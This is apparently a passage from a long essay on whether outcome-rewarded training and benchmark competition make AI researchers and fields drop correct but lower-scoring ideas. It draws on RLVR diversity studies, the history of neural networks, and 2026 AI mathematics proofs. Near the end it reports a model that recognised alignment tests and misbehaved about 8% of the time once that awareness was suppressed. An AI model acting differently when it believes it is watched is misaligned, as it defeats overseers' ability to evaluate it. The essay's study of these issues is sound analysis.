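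In the first 50 steps of training, coverage rose from 0.097 to 0.337, at least partly because the model learned to write its answers in the required format. After that, accuracy rose while variety fell. By step 275, the chance that a single attempt was correct had risen from 5.1% to 28.5%, but coverage had fallen by 67%, to 0.111. In a second run with a different training algorithm, coverage fell by 43%.

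Coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286 even on the 58 puzzles the model solved at both stages. The model stopped solving another 33 puzzles, failing all 2,048 attempts at each.

Zhou and Li measured how often the model starts on a particular type of solution to a puzzle separately from how well it finishes one. They wrote the first number and operation for the model, such as "4 ×", and let it continue. The fully trained model completed the chosen type of solution 1.8% of the time without this help and 21.2% of the time with it. The model at step 50, given the same openings, completed it 11.3% of the time. Training therefore made the model better at finishing these solutions but much less likely to start on them.

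The clearest evidence comes from 28 openings that the model used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When given these openings, the step-275 model completed them 53% of the time, slightly more often than the step-50 model.

Something similar happened with longer word problems. One asks how many cookies somebody baked last year, and a solver can set up an equation or work backwards from the 110 cookies left at the end. The model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct answers before RLVR training, and in none of its 64 attempts afterwards. When trained models were given a first step they no longer chose themselves, they went on to a correct answer 85% of the time on one set of mathematics problems and 71% on another.

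If research ideas behave like this, a laboratory that suspects its model is neglecting an idea can tell the model to start there, and the model may then work on it very competently. This would have helped with a well-known idea such as Prout's. But in the puzzles a program supplied the missing openings, and no program can list the research ideas that nobody has written down. Asking the model for a different method, without naming one, raised coverage by only 0.014.

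Older versions of the model were more useful. Mixing some of the weights from step 50 into the final model raised coverage from 0.111 to 0.152 without reducing accuracy. Splitting the attempts between the two versions raised coverage by 0.10 but reduced accuracy somewhat. Keeping old checkpoints (saved copies of a model from earlier in its training) takes few resources, so a developer could preserve some abandoned ideas this way. Many would still be missing, since the model at step 50 found only a third of the solutions.

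### When more attempts stop helping

A model that rarely produces the right idea can still be useful if it gets many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with p = 1% therefore solves the problem 92% of the time when it has 256 attempts. But in a training group of eight attempts, the chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. When that happens, no attempt differs from the group's average, so the attempts provide no training signal.

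Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, uses this to explain why RLVR can improve a model's first attempt but leave it able to solve fewer problems over many attempts. Until a rare correct method succeeds, updates from easier problems keep changing the same network, so the model may lose the method before it is ever rewarded, even though training does not directly penalize it. The calculation with A and B leaves out this effect because it assumes that every pass rate is known exactly.

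Zhou trained a model on competition mathematics and found that pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. The fall in pass@256 is about as large as the variation between training runs. However, on problems that the original model solved in fewer than 10% of attempts but had a fair chance of solving in 256, pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points. The evidence comes from a single model family and shows only the result of training, not how the correct methods disappeared.

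This mechanism matters for research ideas because success in research is normally rare. An idea that works once in a hundred implementations may never earn a reward, even if its one success would be worth more than everything else in the group.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (October 2026) built five kinds of task that have several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph or choosing ingredients under constraints. They measured the chance that two correct answers to the same problem would differ. For one model, training reduced this chance in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training methods. On the programming tasks, the number of problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

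d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems correctly on all eight attempts at each, but the eight attempts produced only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average. The companies do not publish their full training methods, so we can't say how much of this lack of variety came from outcome rewards. The researchers restored much of the lost variety in their own models by storing one example of each solution and training on all of them equally. They acknowledge that counting solutions does not measure the value of the extra ones.

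Huang and colleagues studied long training runs using two model families and five training recipes. Each time, accuracy rose for a while and then dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to the model concentrating on one strategy per problem until it has too few strategies left for the whole range of problems. Their proof relies on idealised conditions, and they expect occasional runs to avoid this. If they are right, developers have a reason to preserve a variety of strategies, because losing it eventually lowers the score they are trying to raise.

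The solutions that disappeared in these puzzles and mathematics problems were all correct and would have earned the full reward. According to the calculation, a lower-scoring approach should do even worse, but nobody in these studies measured how much worse.

Sinha and colleagues studied something closer to the choice between theories, using tasks in which several hypotheses fit the same evidence. In one task, the model saw the results of some interventions and had to propose causal diagrams. After standard training, it found 16% of the diagrams that fit. In a task about gene interactions, it found 9.5% of the possible rules. With a reward that gives less credit for common answers, it found 44% and 61%, respectively. In 1590, Copernicus's and Brahe's systems also fit the same planetary observations. A model with standard training would tend to settle on whichever system it already proposed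 more often.

### Training that keeps or widens variety

Some of what looks like new ability after RLVR is better selection among answers the model could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29.

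Other experiments did find new abilities. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model failed to solve a family of artificial programming problems even with 128 attempts at each. After several stages of reinforcement learning, it solved every problem in the test set. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL, a method that trains for much longer than usual, limits how much the model can change, and periodically resets the training. Its developers report solutions they could not get by sampling the original model, with the largest gains on tasks where that model had been weakest.

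Gains and losses can happen in the same training run. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

Stopping after the fifth pass through the training problems would have avoided much of this loss while barely lowering pass@1. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% on two hard benchmarks, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks.

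The training that comes before RLVR also seems to matter. Zhou and Li compared a model that went straight to RLVR with OLMo-3, which first learned from worked examples and then from comparisons between better and worse answers. They measured the share of each model's attempts that used a different sequence of calculations. It fell from 78% to 44% in the first model but only from 77% to 76% in OLMo-3, whose accuracy rose from 45% to 61%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the earlier stages may not fully explain the result. In a more direct test on the number puzzles, Zhou and Li trained a model on examples that showed several solutions to each puzzle. It reached a coverage of 0.709 and an accuracy of 33%, compared with 0.268 and 43% for the RLVR model in their second run.

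Premise 3 is therefore a tendency of outcome-verified training whose strength depends on developers' choices. But the experiments that widened what a model could solve all used problems where a correct answer passes as soon as the model finds it, and longer training gives the model more chances to find one. If a right theory still scores below its rival, longer training of the same kind mostly keeps lowering the theory's probability.

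## Benchmarks as a filter on machine learning research

Rewarding outcomes can make lower-scoring work rarer in a whole field as well as in a single model. In a field, this can happen without a training algorithm if papers, jobs and grants go mostly to whoever gets the best score. Machine learning has worked largely this way since the late 1980s, and its most successful method, the neural network, was out of favour for most of two decades before it became dominant.

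### What a new method has to beat

Machine learning benchmarks usually come with a public ranking of models by score, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts as a basic part of a benchmark. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this kind of competition to 1985, when Allen Sears of DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed a speech recognition contest. The grant would go to the makers of the program that transcribed the most words correctly from new recordings. The main machine learning conferences eventually treated a record score as necessary for accepting a paper.

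A new method competes at a disadvantage, partly because its rival may have had years of tuning. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) made training a small language model up to twice as fast by tuning a single setting in a popular recipe. The new method's budget is also usually small, because few people will pay for a large run of something unproven. And the measure of success tends to suit the established method. Machine learning papers once commonly plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, according to Koch and Peterson, but most now print a table of final accuracies, so a method gets no credit for learning from little data.

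If only record scores count, the safest way to get one is to improve the current best system slightly. Koch and Peterson think this explains part of the field's conservatism.

### Curves that cross

Suppose an old method has an error rate of 40% × C^(−0.1) and a new one has 60% × C^(−0.2), where C is the computing budget and C = 1 is what a small laboratory can afford. The new method is worse at C = 1 but improves faster as C grows.

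| Budget C | Old method's error | New method's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 31.8% | 37.9% |
| 58 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 15.1% |

In general, if each error rate has the form a × C^(−b), the curves cross at

C* = (a_new / a_old)^(1/(b_new − b_old)),

which here is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Poor tuning can move this point a long way. If bad settings make the new method waste half its computing, the curves cross at about 231 instead.

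A benchmark at one fixed budget doesn't measure the slopes. A researcher who could run experiments up to C = 10 might notice that the new method was improving faster and extend both curves to estimate where they cross. That estimate would be fragile, because real curves can bend and because the predicted crossing could be anywhere from 28 to about 170 if the new method's measured error at C = 10 were off by 5%.

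### Neural networks before and after 2012

A neural network is made of layers of simple units and learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks could not solve certain easy problems, and interest collapsed. Interest revived in the 1980s with backpropagation, an efficient way to train networks with several layers, then faded again. In Communications of the ACM, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher and former sceptic, recalls a joke from the 1990s and 2000s that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance at a leading conference.

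A commenter on Patel's essay is partly right that the field ignored neural networks because they gave worse results. Malik says they had little success on the benchmarks that vision researchers cared about. But across machine learning as a whole, Koch and Peterson find that the main types of method were reasonably close in accuracy at the time. Koch and Peterson think neural networks lost favour largely because they were hard to train. Rivals such as support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes of example, had better mathematical guarantees.

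Malik names Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Jürgen Schmidhuber among the few who persisted. In the 1990s LeCun worked at Bell Labs, whose parent company had a commercial use for networks that could read cheques. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small programme under Hinton that also included Bengio and LeCun, and the funding did not depend on winning benchmarks.

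In 2012, Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet contest. The contest had about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test photograph, and an error meant that none was right. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger set of photographs. A single network scored 18.2%, which would still have won easily. The network got 17.0% on the 2010 version of the contest, where other methods had taken two years to go from 28.2% to 25.7%.

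Koch and Peterson describe the network as nearly identical in design to one LeCun had built in 1989, but with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Most computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a year or two.

Hand-designed methods seem to have done better than neural networks on small datasets and worse on large ones. Malik says that earlier vision datasets had too few examples to train such large networks, so the benchmarks of the 2000s tested neural networks at a scale that favored hand-designed methods. The networks' low scores were accurate, but they were little indication of how the networks would perform with a hundred times as much data.

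### Chips and money

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, attributes most of the delay to computer chips. She uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors are slow at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. Graphics chips do it well, but companies had developed them for games and films. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group solved the same problem with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

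Hooker worries that chips designed for today's networks will make it harder to try anything else. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips. Designing a new chip takes two or three years and $30–80 million, which is hard to justify for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, a way of generating text that competes with the transformer design behind most current language models. Either idea might be worse than the designs it competes with, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

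Koch and Peterson provide more systematic evidence, drawn from interviews with researchers, officials and executives and from estimates of how often AI papers used each main type of method from 1993 to 2018. Work on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, while work on the other types stayed roughly level. Since the field was growing fast, their share of papers shrank. If a field grows by 20% a year, a method with constant output falls to 40% of its former share in five years. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that benchmarks and large networks reinforced each other, because the networks were highly accurate and too opaque to judge easily in other ways.

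This supports premise 3 for a field, but in a weaker form than for a model. A model's probabilities must add up to 100%, so whatever one idea gains the others lose, whereas a growing field can keep the same number of people working on an unfashionable method. The data can't separate the effect of benchmarks from that of cheap graphics chips or of money from Google and Facebook, which Koch and Peterson consider just as important. They also don't show that any neglected method would have overtaken neural networks, although some were easier to explain or needed less data.

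### The case for benchmarks

Neural networks often fared better on benchmarks than in expert opinion. Around the time of the ImageNet result, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper from LeCun's group on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Malik had told Hinton that only results on the field's own datasets would persuade its researchers, and such results did. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without such benchmarks, neural networks might have taken many more years to be accepted, and "perhaps it wouldn't have happened even now".

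Something similar had happened in speech recognition. Linguists dismissed hidden Markov models, which use statistics instead of grammar rules to find the most likely words, as "dumb engineering". In DARPA's first contest, in 1987, one of these models narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year it won decisively.

Before benchmarks, researchers depended on patrons. DARPA gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million in 1963, much of it for Minsky, and similar sums followed every year with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, who benefited from this system, recalled that students of a few leading figures were "in". Veterans interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) call it "patient money" and say that it was concentrated in a few American institutions. Patel's proposal to keep dormant research programmes alive needs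 money like this. But DARPA's went mainly to programs that followed hand-written rules, and it did little for neural networks. A public dataset and two gaming cards were enough for Hinton's group to win without the approval of the field's leaders. (Someone still has to choose the tests. In an interview with AIhub, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch discusses a study in which about a dozen institutions had made the datasets behind at least half of all dataset use.)

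Most methods that lose on benchmarks are in fact worse. Wen and colleagues tested ten alternatives to AdamW, the standard rule for updating a language model's weights during training. Earlier papers had claimed that such alternatives made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Against a carefully tuned AdamW, none was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup for the largest models was only about 1.1 times. Many of the earlier claims relied on a badly tuned baseline, so they would have failed a stricter benchmark.

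*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts many of the criticisms of benchmarks but still calls deep learning "a triumph for the benchmarking enterprise". This fairly describes 2012 but leaves out the earlier years, when neural networks survived on other support because neither ImageNet nor suitable chips existed yet. Premise 4, that nothing else restores lost ideas, was false in this case, but only because a few people had funding that did not depend on benchmark scores.

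Obstinacy does not generally lead to success. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed the careers of more than 5,000 machine learning researchers over 20 years. Those who were already successful, or who belonged to established teams, were slower to take up the new methods. After 2012, researchers who stayed closer to their old topics published more papers but had less impact, as measured by citations. Citations partly track fashion, so this doesn't prove that the old topics were worthless. These researchers were about as stubborn in 2013 as Hinton had been in 2003, so a funder could not have used stubbornness to distinguish them from him.

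### Whether small tests pick the right methods

Recent experiments show that rankings sometimes reverse, even over modest changes in scale. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a limited set of training text. With a model of 35 million parameters (adjustable numbers), 36 repetitions worked better than 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 worked better than 36, raising the probability the model gave to the correct next piece of text by about 15% on average.

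Wen and colleagues found that the best update rule depends on the amount of data. A rule called Muon worked best with less data, but two others, Soap and Kron, beat it at eight times the usual amount. Rankings could also change during a single run, so stopping early might mean picking the wrong rule. For this reason, *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) recommends testing across a grid of model sizes and amounts of data.

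*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) measures how well neural networks match activity in the brain's visual areas. It reports that a network modelled on the brain does well with very little training, but transformers can overtake it when they train on much more data.

In other cases a small test gets the order right but the size of the difference badly wrong. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2017 gives about 77 times. The transformer was already ahead in the small tests, so it would have passed a benchmark, but its advantage on the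 easy target was only about a tenth of the advantage estimated for 2017 budgets. By contrast, a set of later improvements to the transformer gave about the same benefit at every scale they tested.

Small experiments often predict the results of larger ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) finds that changes to the training data affect small and large models in much the same way. Small models predicted the results of a 760-million-parameter model better as their computing budget grew. Model rankings can also stay stable when the test changes. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet in 2019, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed. However, *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should value ideas over scores, cites other studies in which the order depended heavily on the test set.

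We can't use these reversals to estimate how often a good idea scores poorly on a benchmark, because researchers could only find the reversals that were within their budgets. Neural networks needed data and chips that did not exist in 1995, so no experiment that year could have shown at what scale they would overtake competing methods.

### Narrower topics

Benchmarks and AI tools may also affect which questions scientists ask. A study of 41 million papers, cited by Djajadikerta, found that scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but that AI-assisted work as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. Using AI can therefore benefit each scientist while narrowing the field. Djajadikerta argues that AI draws scientists towards problems with plenty of data and well-established theories. But the comparison does not rule out that scientists already working on such problems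 were more likely to adopt AI.

Methods have shifted more clearly than topics. According to *From inference to prediction* (2026), the number of papers using deep learning has grown faster than total scientific output since 2015 in all four broad areas of science. The number using linear and logistic regression, which scientists often use to estimate how one factor affects another, has stagnated or grown more slowly than their fields. Despite this change in methods, scientists may still be asking just as many different questions.

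## Whether faster research removes the problem

Premise 4 is that nothing restores an idea once training has made it rare. If AI researchers work fast enough, restoring it may be unnecessary. An agent might develop a weak theory into a mature one within days, before anyone has time to drop it. It might also skip the weak version and go from Ptolemy's astronomy to Newton's without proposing that the planets move in circles around the Sun.

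### Thinking time and waiting time

How much speed would help depends on why the historical delays were so long.

| Delay | Years | What people lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Copernicus's book to Newton's *Principia* | 1543–1687 | Mostly ideas and mathematics, but also Brahe's observations |
| Copernicus's book to a measured parallax | 1543–1838 | Much finer instruments |
| Prout's hypothesis to isotopes | 1815–1913 | Radioactivity, and ways to tell apart atoms of one element |
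| Mercury's anomaly to general relativity | 1859–1915 | Mostly ideas and mathematics |
| Wegener's theory to general acceptance | 1912–1960s | Surveys of the ocean floor |

Even the first delay was partly spent collecting observations. Kepler took about five years to get from Brahe's records to the ellipse, and a modern computer could do his arithmetic in seconds. But Mars is opposite the Sun, where its position is most informative, only once every 26 months or so. Kepler used ten of these occasions from Brahe's records, and they took twenty years to accumulate. He also rejected one of his own models because it was wrong by 8 arcminutes. Observations before Brahe's were accurate only to about 10 arcminutes, so no amount of thought in 1550 could have exposed that error.

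If a delay consists of T years of thinking and W years of waiting, and AI speeds up the thinking by a factor of s, the new delay is T/s + W. Suppose, as a rough guess, that 120 of the 144 years between Copernicus and Newton were thinking time. Thinking a hundred times faster would cut the delay from 144 years to 1.2 + 24, or about 25. The same speedup would have done little for Prout's followers, because they were waiting for a discovery in another field.

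Some evidence is delayed only because nobody has thought of the right experiment, and faster research could shorten that delay. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896 using uranium salts and photographic plates, both of which had been around for about half a century. A large population of AI researchers trying cheap, odd experiments might have found it decades earlier. Faster thinking would have helped less with evidence from the ocean floor, because collecting it required ships.

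Faster research also doesn't help if training speeds up too. In the earlier example of approaches A and B, B needed 200 attempts to catch up, and with strong training it got little more than 90. An agent that works ten times as fast makes those attempts in a tenth of the time, but training still steers it away from B after the same number of attempts. Speed saves B only if the date of the next update stays fixed, so that the agent can make all 200 attempts before they are scored.

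### Getting through the bad stage unscored

Rewarding only the outcome has an advantage that Patel overlooks. The verifier doesn't score intermediate stages, so it cannot penalise a bad one. Within a single long project, an agent could try circular orbits around the Sun, find that they put Mars 5 degrees out of place, replace them with ellipses and submit only the ellipses. Patel's doubt that gradient descent would ever move to Copernicus's theory applies best when every step is scored, as in autoresearch.

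Faster research removes the problem only if a project is long enough to develop the theory until it predicts better, and the data for the last step already exist. An agent working on heliocentrism in 1550 would have had to submit circular orbits or nothing, because Tycho Brahe had not yet made the observations that Kepler used to find elliptical ones.

### The mathematics of 2026

AI agents have already completed a long project with no reward along the way. In September 2026, they solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), this took about 88 hours, and the successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once. If they had all run from start to finish, that would be about a century of continuous work. Writing and checking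 the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours.

Staff at OpenAI steered the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to show that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff took this to mean that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents from other famous problems and told them about the Euler result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later shared the most useful insights between groups. The account does not list the approaches that failed.

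The solution also depended on an idea that people had kept working on. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method called forcing, which uses the term for an outside force in the equations. Scientific American reports that most experts thought this term inconsequential and usually left it out. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up the method about a year before the solution and made slow progress until August. OpenAI's proof followed a similar method, according to Scientific American. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted it after hearing of the pair's progress, while OpenAI says it saw none of their work before they released it. On either account, humans had developed the method before the agents used it to solve the problem.

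An earlier run at Anthropic left a much better record of abandoned routes. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. A staff member who is not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the whole hypothesis. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In a second session, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, called sub-agents.

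Claude's own account of that session, Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, sorts the 60 launches by what became of them. Two produced the core ideas and 13 checked results. Thirty were attempts on the hypothesis that Claude files as "refuted, closed or unused". (Claude wrote this from the logs and no human edited it, so the sorting is Claude's judgement.)

A sub-agent's failed attempt later proved useful. It had tried to build a mathematical object that would have made the hypothesis true, but found that a quantity that had to be positive was negative in places. The coordinating copy of Claude reported this as a dead end and did nothing with it for twelve hours. When the human asked for more ideas, the coordinator suggested using the negative part to limit how many zeros could lie off the line. The next sub-agent showed that this could not work either, but it proved that at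 least half the zeros are on the line by counting the positive part instead. Another sub-agent then raised the proportion to two thirds with an inequality not suggested in its instructions.

The failed idea came back because the first sub-agent had left a written report, the later one had instructions to read it, and somebody asked. The account describes the human's contribution as "thin in content and decisive in direction". Much of it was encouragement to continue.

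Claude's estimates would have been a poor guide to what was worth working on. The coordinator at first thought the one-half result was probably wrong. Later, a sub-agent assigned to find errors gave the two-thirds result about a 0.4 chance of holding, though that result has since passed a check in Lean.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with the full hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of success within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Alpöge's timeline runs for 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge describes steering the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler problem, after which Claude made progress. An agent choosing its own projects by Claude's forecast would probably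 have chosen something else.

Now that a proof exists, mathematicians could check the August failures for right ideas that Claude dropped too early. One of the thirty closed routes used a "theta tower", and the November proof chains together theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The resemblance may be superficial. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American in August that there was no pathway from Claude's approaches to the full hypothesis, and the main August argument is quite different from the November one. But a careful comparison would give some idea of how often an AI researcher abandons a route that could have worked.

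The third major result, VP ≠ VNP, concerns polynomials that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 70-page paper by Claude with about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. So the two companies' models did not settle on one route, although two proofs are little evidence of how varied their failed attempts were.

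### Obstinacy on request

In mathematics, a paragraph of instructions seems to produce much of the obstinacy that Patel wants from AI scientists. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved a 50-year-old problem in under an hour. According to The Decoder, the prompt told the model to assume that a complete proof existed, and ruled out both partial results and the answer that the problem was unsolved. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was there to get the model to make the effort. Sutherland also thinks that a problem's reputation for difficulty can be self-fulfilling, because people spend less time on it.

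This weakens premise 4. If training has made a model quick to give up on ideas, a user can apparently override much of that habit in the prompt, but the user still has to know which idea the model should keep pursuing.

Obstinacy is also much safer in mathematics. A model told to assume that a false conjecture has a proof will waste computing time, but the checker will reject any bad proof it produces. Agents told in 1883 to assume that atoms are vortex rings could have kept repairing the theory for years, with many of the repairs consistent with the data.

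### What a proof checker settles

The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, and the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day after its release. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that they confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. They checked the proof's validity with several independently written checkers.

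None of this required anyone to find the proof plausible or even understand it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide for human readers that still assumes thirteen steps of the argument. The computer checks of the full proof had finished with no errors the day before.

A test between scientific theories is weaker than a proof check in several ways. Ding and colleagues rank the checks available to research agents in eight tiers, with proof checkers at the top, program tests and physical experiments next, and a model's opinion in the lowest group. A proof that passes stays proved, but a theory can fail later, as Newton's did on Mercury's orbit after passing nearly every test for two centuries. A theory can also fail a test because a hidden background assumption is false, while a proof's assumptions must all be stated.

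More important for Patel's argument, a proof checker never scores a wrong proof above a right one. Half of a correct proof gets zero, but so does a wrong proof. Experiments, however, can favour a false theory over a true one for decades. The mathematical results therefore show that AI systems can work for a long time without reward, but none of these runs measured whether the systems would keep working on a theory while the evidence favoured its rival.

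When two theories predict the same observations, collecting more of those observations does not help separate them, as Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) point out in *Discovery Foundation Models*. Researchers need a different measurement, or an intervention, for which the theories predict different results. To decide between the systems of Copernicus and Brahe, astronomers had to look at the stars instead of the planets. Fast thinking could help a great deal in finding such a measurement, but someone would still have to build the instrument.

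### If nobody keeps the theory

If every laboratory drops a correct theory but the decisive evidence turns up thirty years later anyway, a fast AI researcher might then rebuild the theory in an afternoon. The delay would do little harm, because nobody could have confirmed the theory sooner. The discovery of isotopes and the surveys of the ocean floor mostly fit this pattern, since both came from work with other purposes.

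The loss is more serious when nobody would find the evidence without the theory. Einstein's theory predicted how much the Sun bends starlight, so astronomers travelled to the solar eclipse of 1919 to measure it. James Bradley found the yearly tilt in starlight while looking for parallax. If nobody had been working on these theories, astronomers would have had much less reason to look, and thinking faster would not have produced the measurements.

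Faster research protects a theory best when its delay was mostly time spent thinking, or when other work will supply the evidence. It protects a theory least when supporters must first persuade someone to pay for an expensive test.

### Testing with old texts and invented worlds

A more direct test could use a language model trained only on text from before a certain date. For example, an experimenter could train a model on text up to 1900 and ask it to explain Mercury's orbit. The training text would have to exclude later knowledge, including modern footnotes in old books. But success would only show that the model can find a later theory, while premise 4 is about whether it keeps working on a theory that currently predicts less well than a rival.

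To measure that, the experimenter could stop the text at 1883 and ask the model to divide 100 units of research effort among the theories of matter then available. The experimenter would then train it on checks that chemists and physicists could have run at the time, and ask again. If Prout's share fell from 10 units to 1, training would have suppressed a partly right idea. The vortex atom's share matters just as much, because a model that gave both theories 10 units throughout would have kept Prout's idea without distinguishing it from a wrong one.

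Simulated worlds avoid the problem of leaked knowledge, and the experimenter can run them many times. Suppose the agents live on a planet that moves, and the nearest star shifts by 1 arcsecond over the year. Their telescope's error starts at 60 arcseconds and halves every ten rounds, so the shift becomes visible at round 60. Until then, the agents earn rewards for their predictions, and a stationary-planet theory predicts at least as well as a moving-planet theory. The experimenter records how often at least one agent is still working on the moving-planet theory at round 60. In half the worlds, the planet should be at rest, so that blind persistence also has a downside.

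Two changes to this design would test the argument from speed. One is to give the agents ten times as much thinking per round and see whether faster thought stops them from abandoning the right theory. The other is to make the telescope improve only when agents choose to work on it, which would show whether they ever build the instrument they need.

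## What automated alignment research could lose

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, including systems much more capable than today's. Losing a correct idea could do more harm here than in astronomy. Copernicans could wait for better telescopes, but people might not learn that they needed a neglected alignment idea until a powerful system had caused a disaster.

The most important question is how a future system will act when it has the chance to do serious harm. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody can score this behavior in advance. Researchers can't safely give the system that chance and watch what it does, so they measure proxies. For example, they might test how honestly a model answers questions, or try a technique on a weaker model deliberately trained to misbehave.

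Proxies can stop working just when their results look best. In 2025, Anthropic's alignment tests of its new model Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from late that year by researchers at Google DeepMind, explains that the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers then weakened the model's internal signal that it was in a test, and it misbehaved about 8% of the time. An AI researcher rewarded for lowering the misbehaviour rate in the original tests would already have received the maximum reward.

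### Nine agents and one score

Automated alignment researchers (AARs) are AI agents that propose, run and refine alignment experiments. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AARs the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for the problem of people supervising systems smarter than they are. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. The models' main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

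The agents' score was the share of a performance gap that they recovered:

PGR = (a − w)/(s − w).

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and a is the strong model's accuracy after training with the new method. If w were 60% and s were 80%, an a of 75% would give a score of 0.75.

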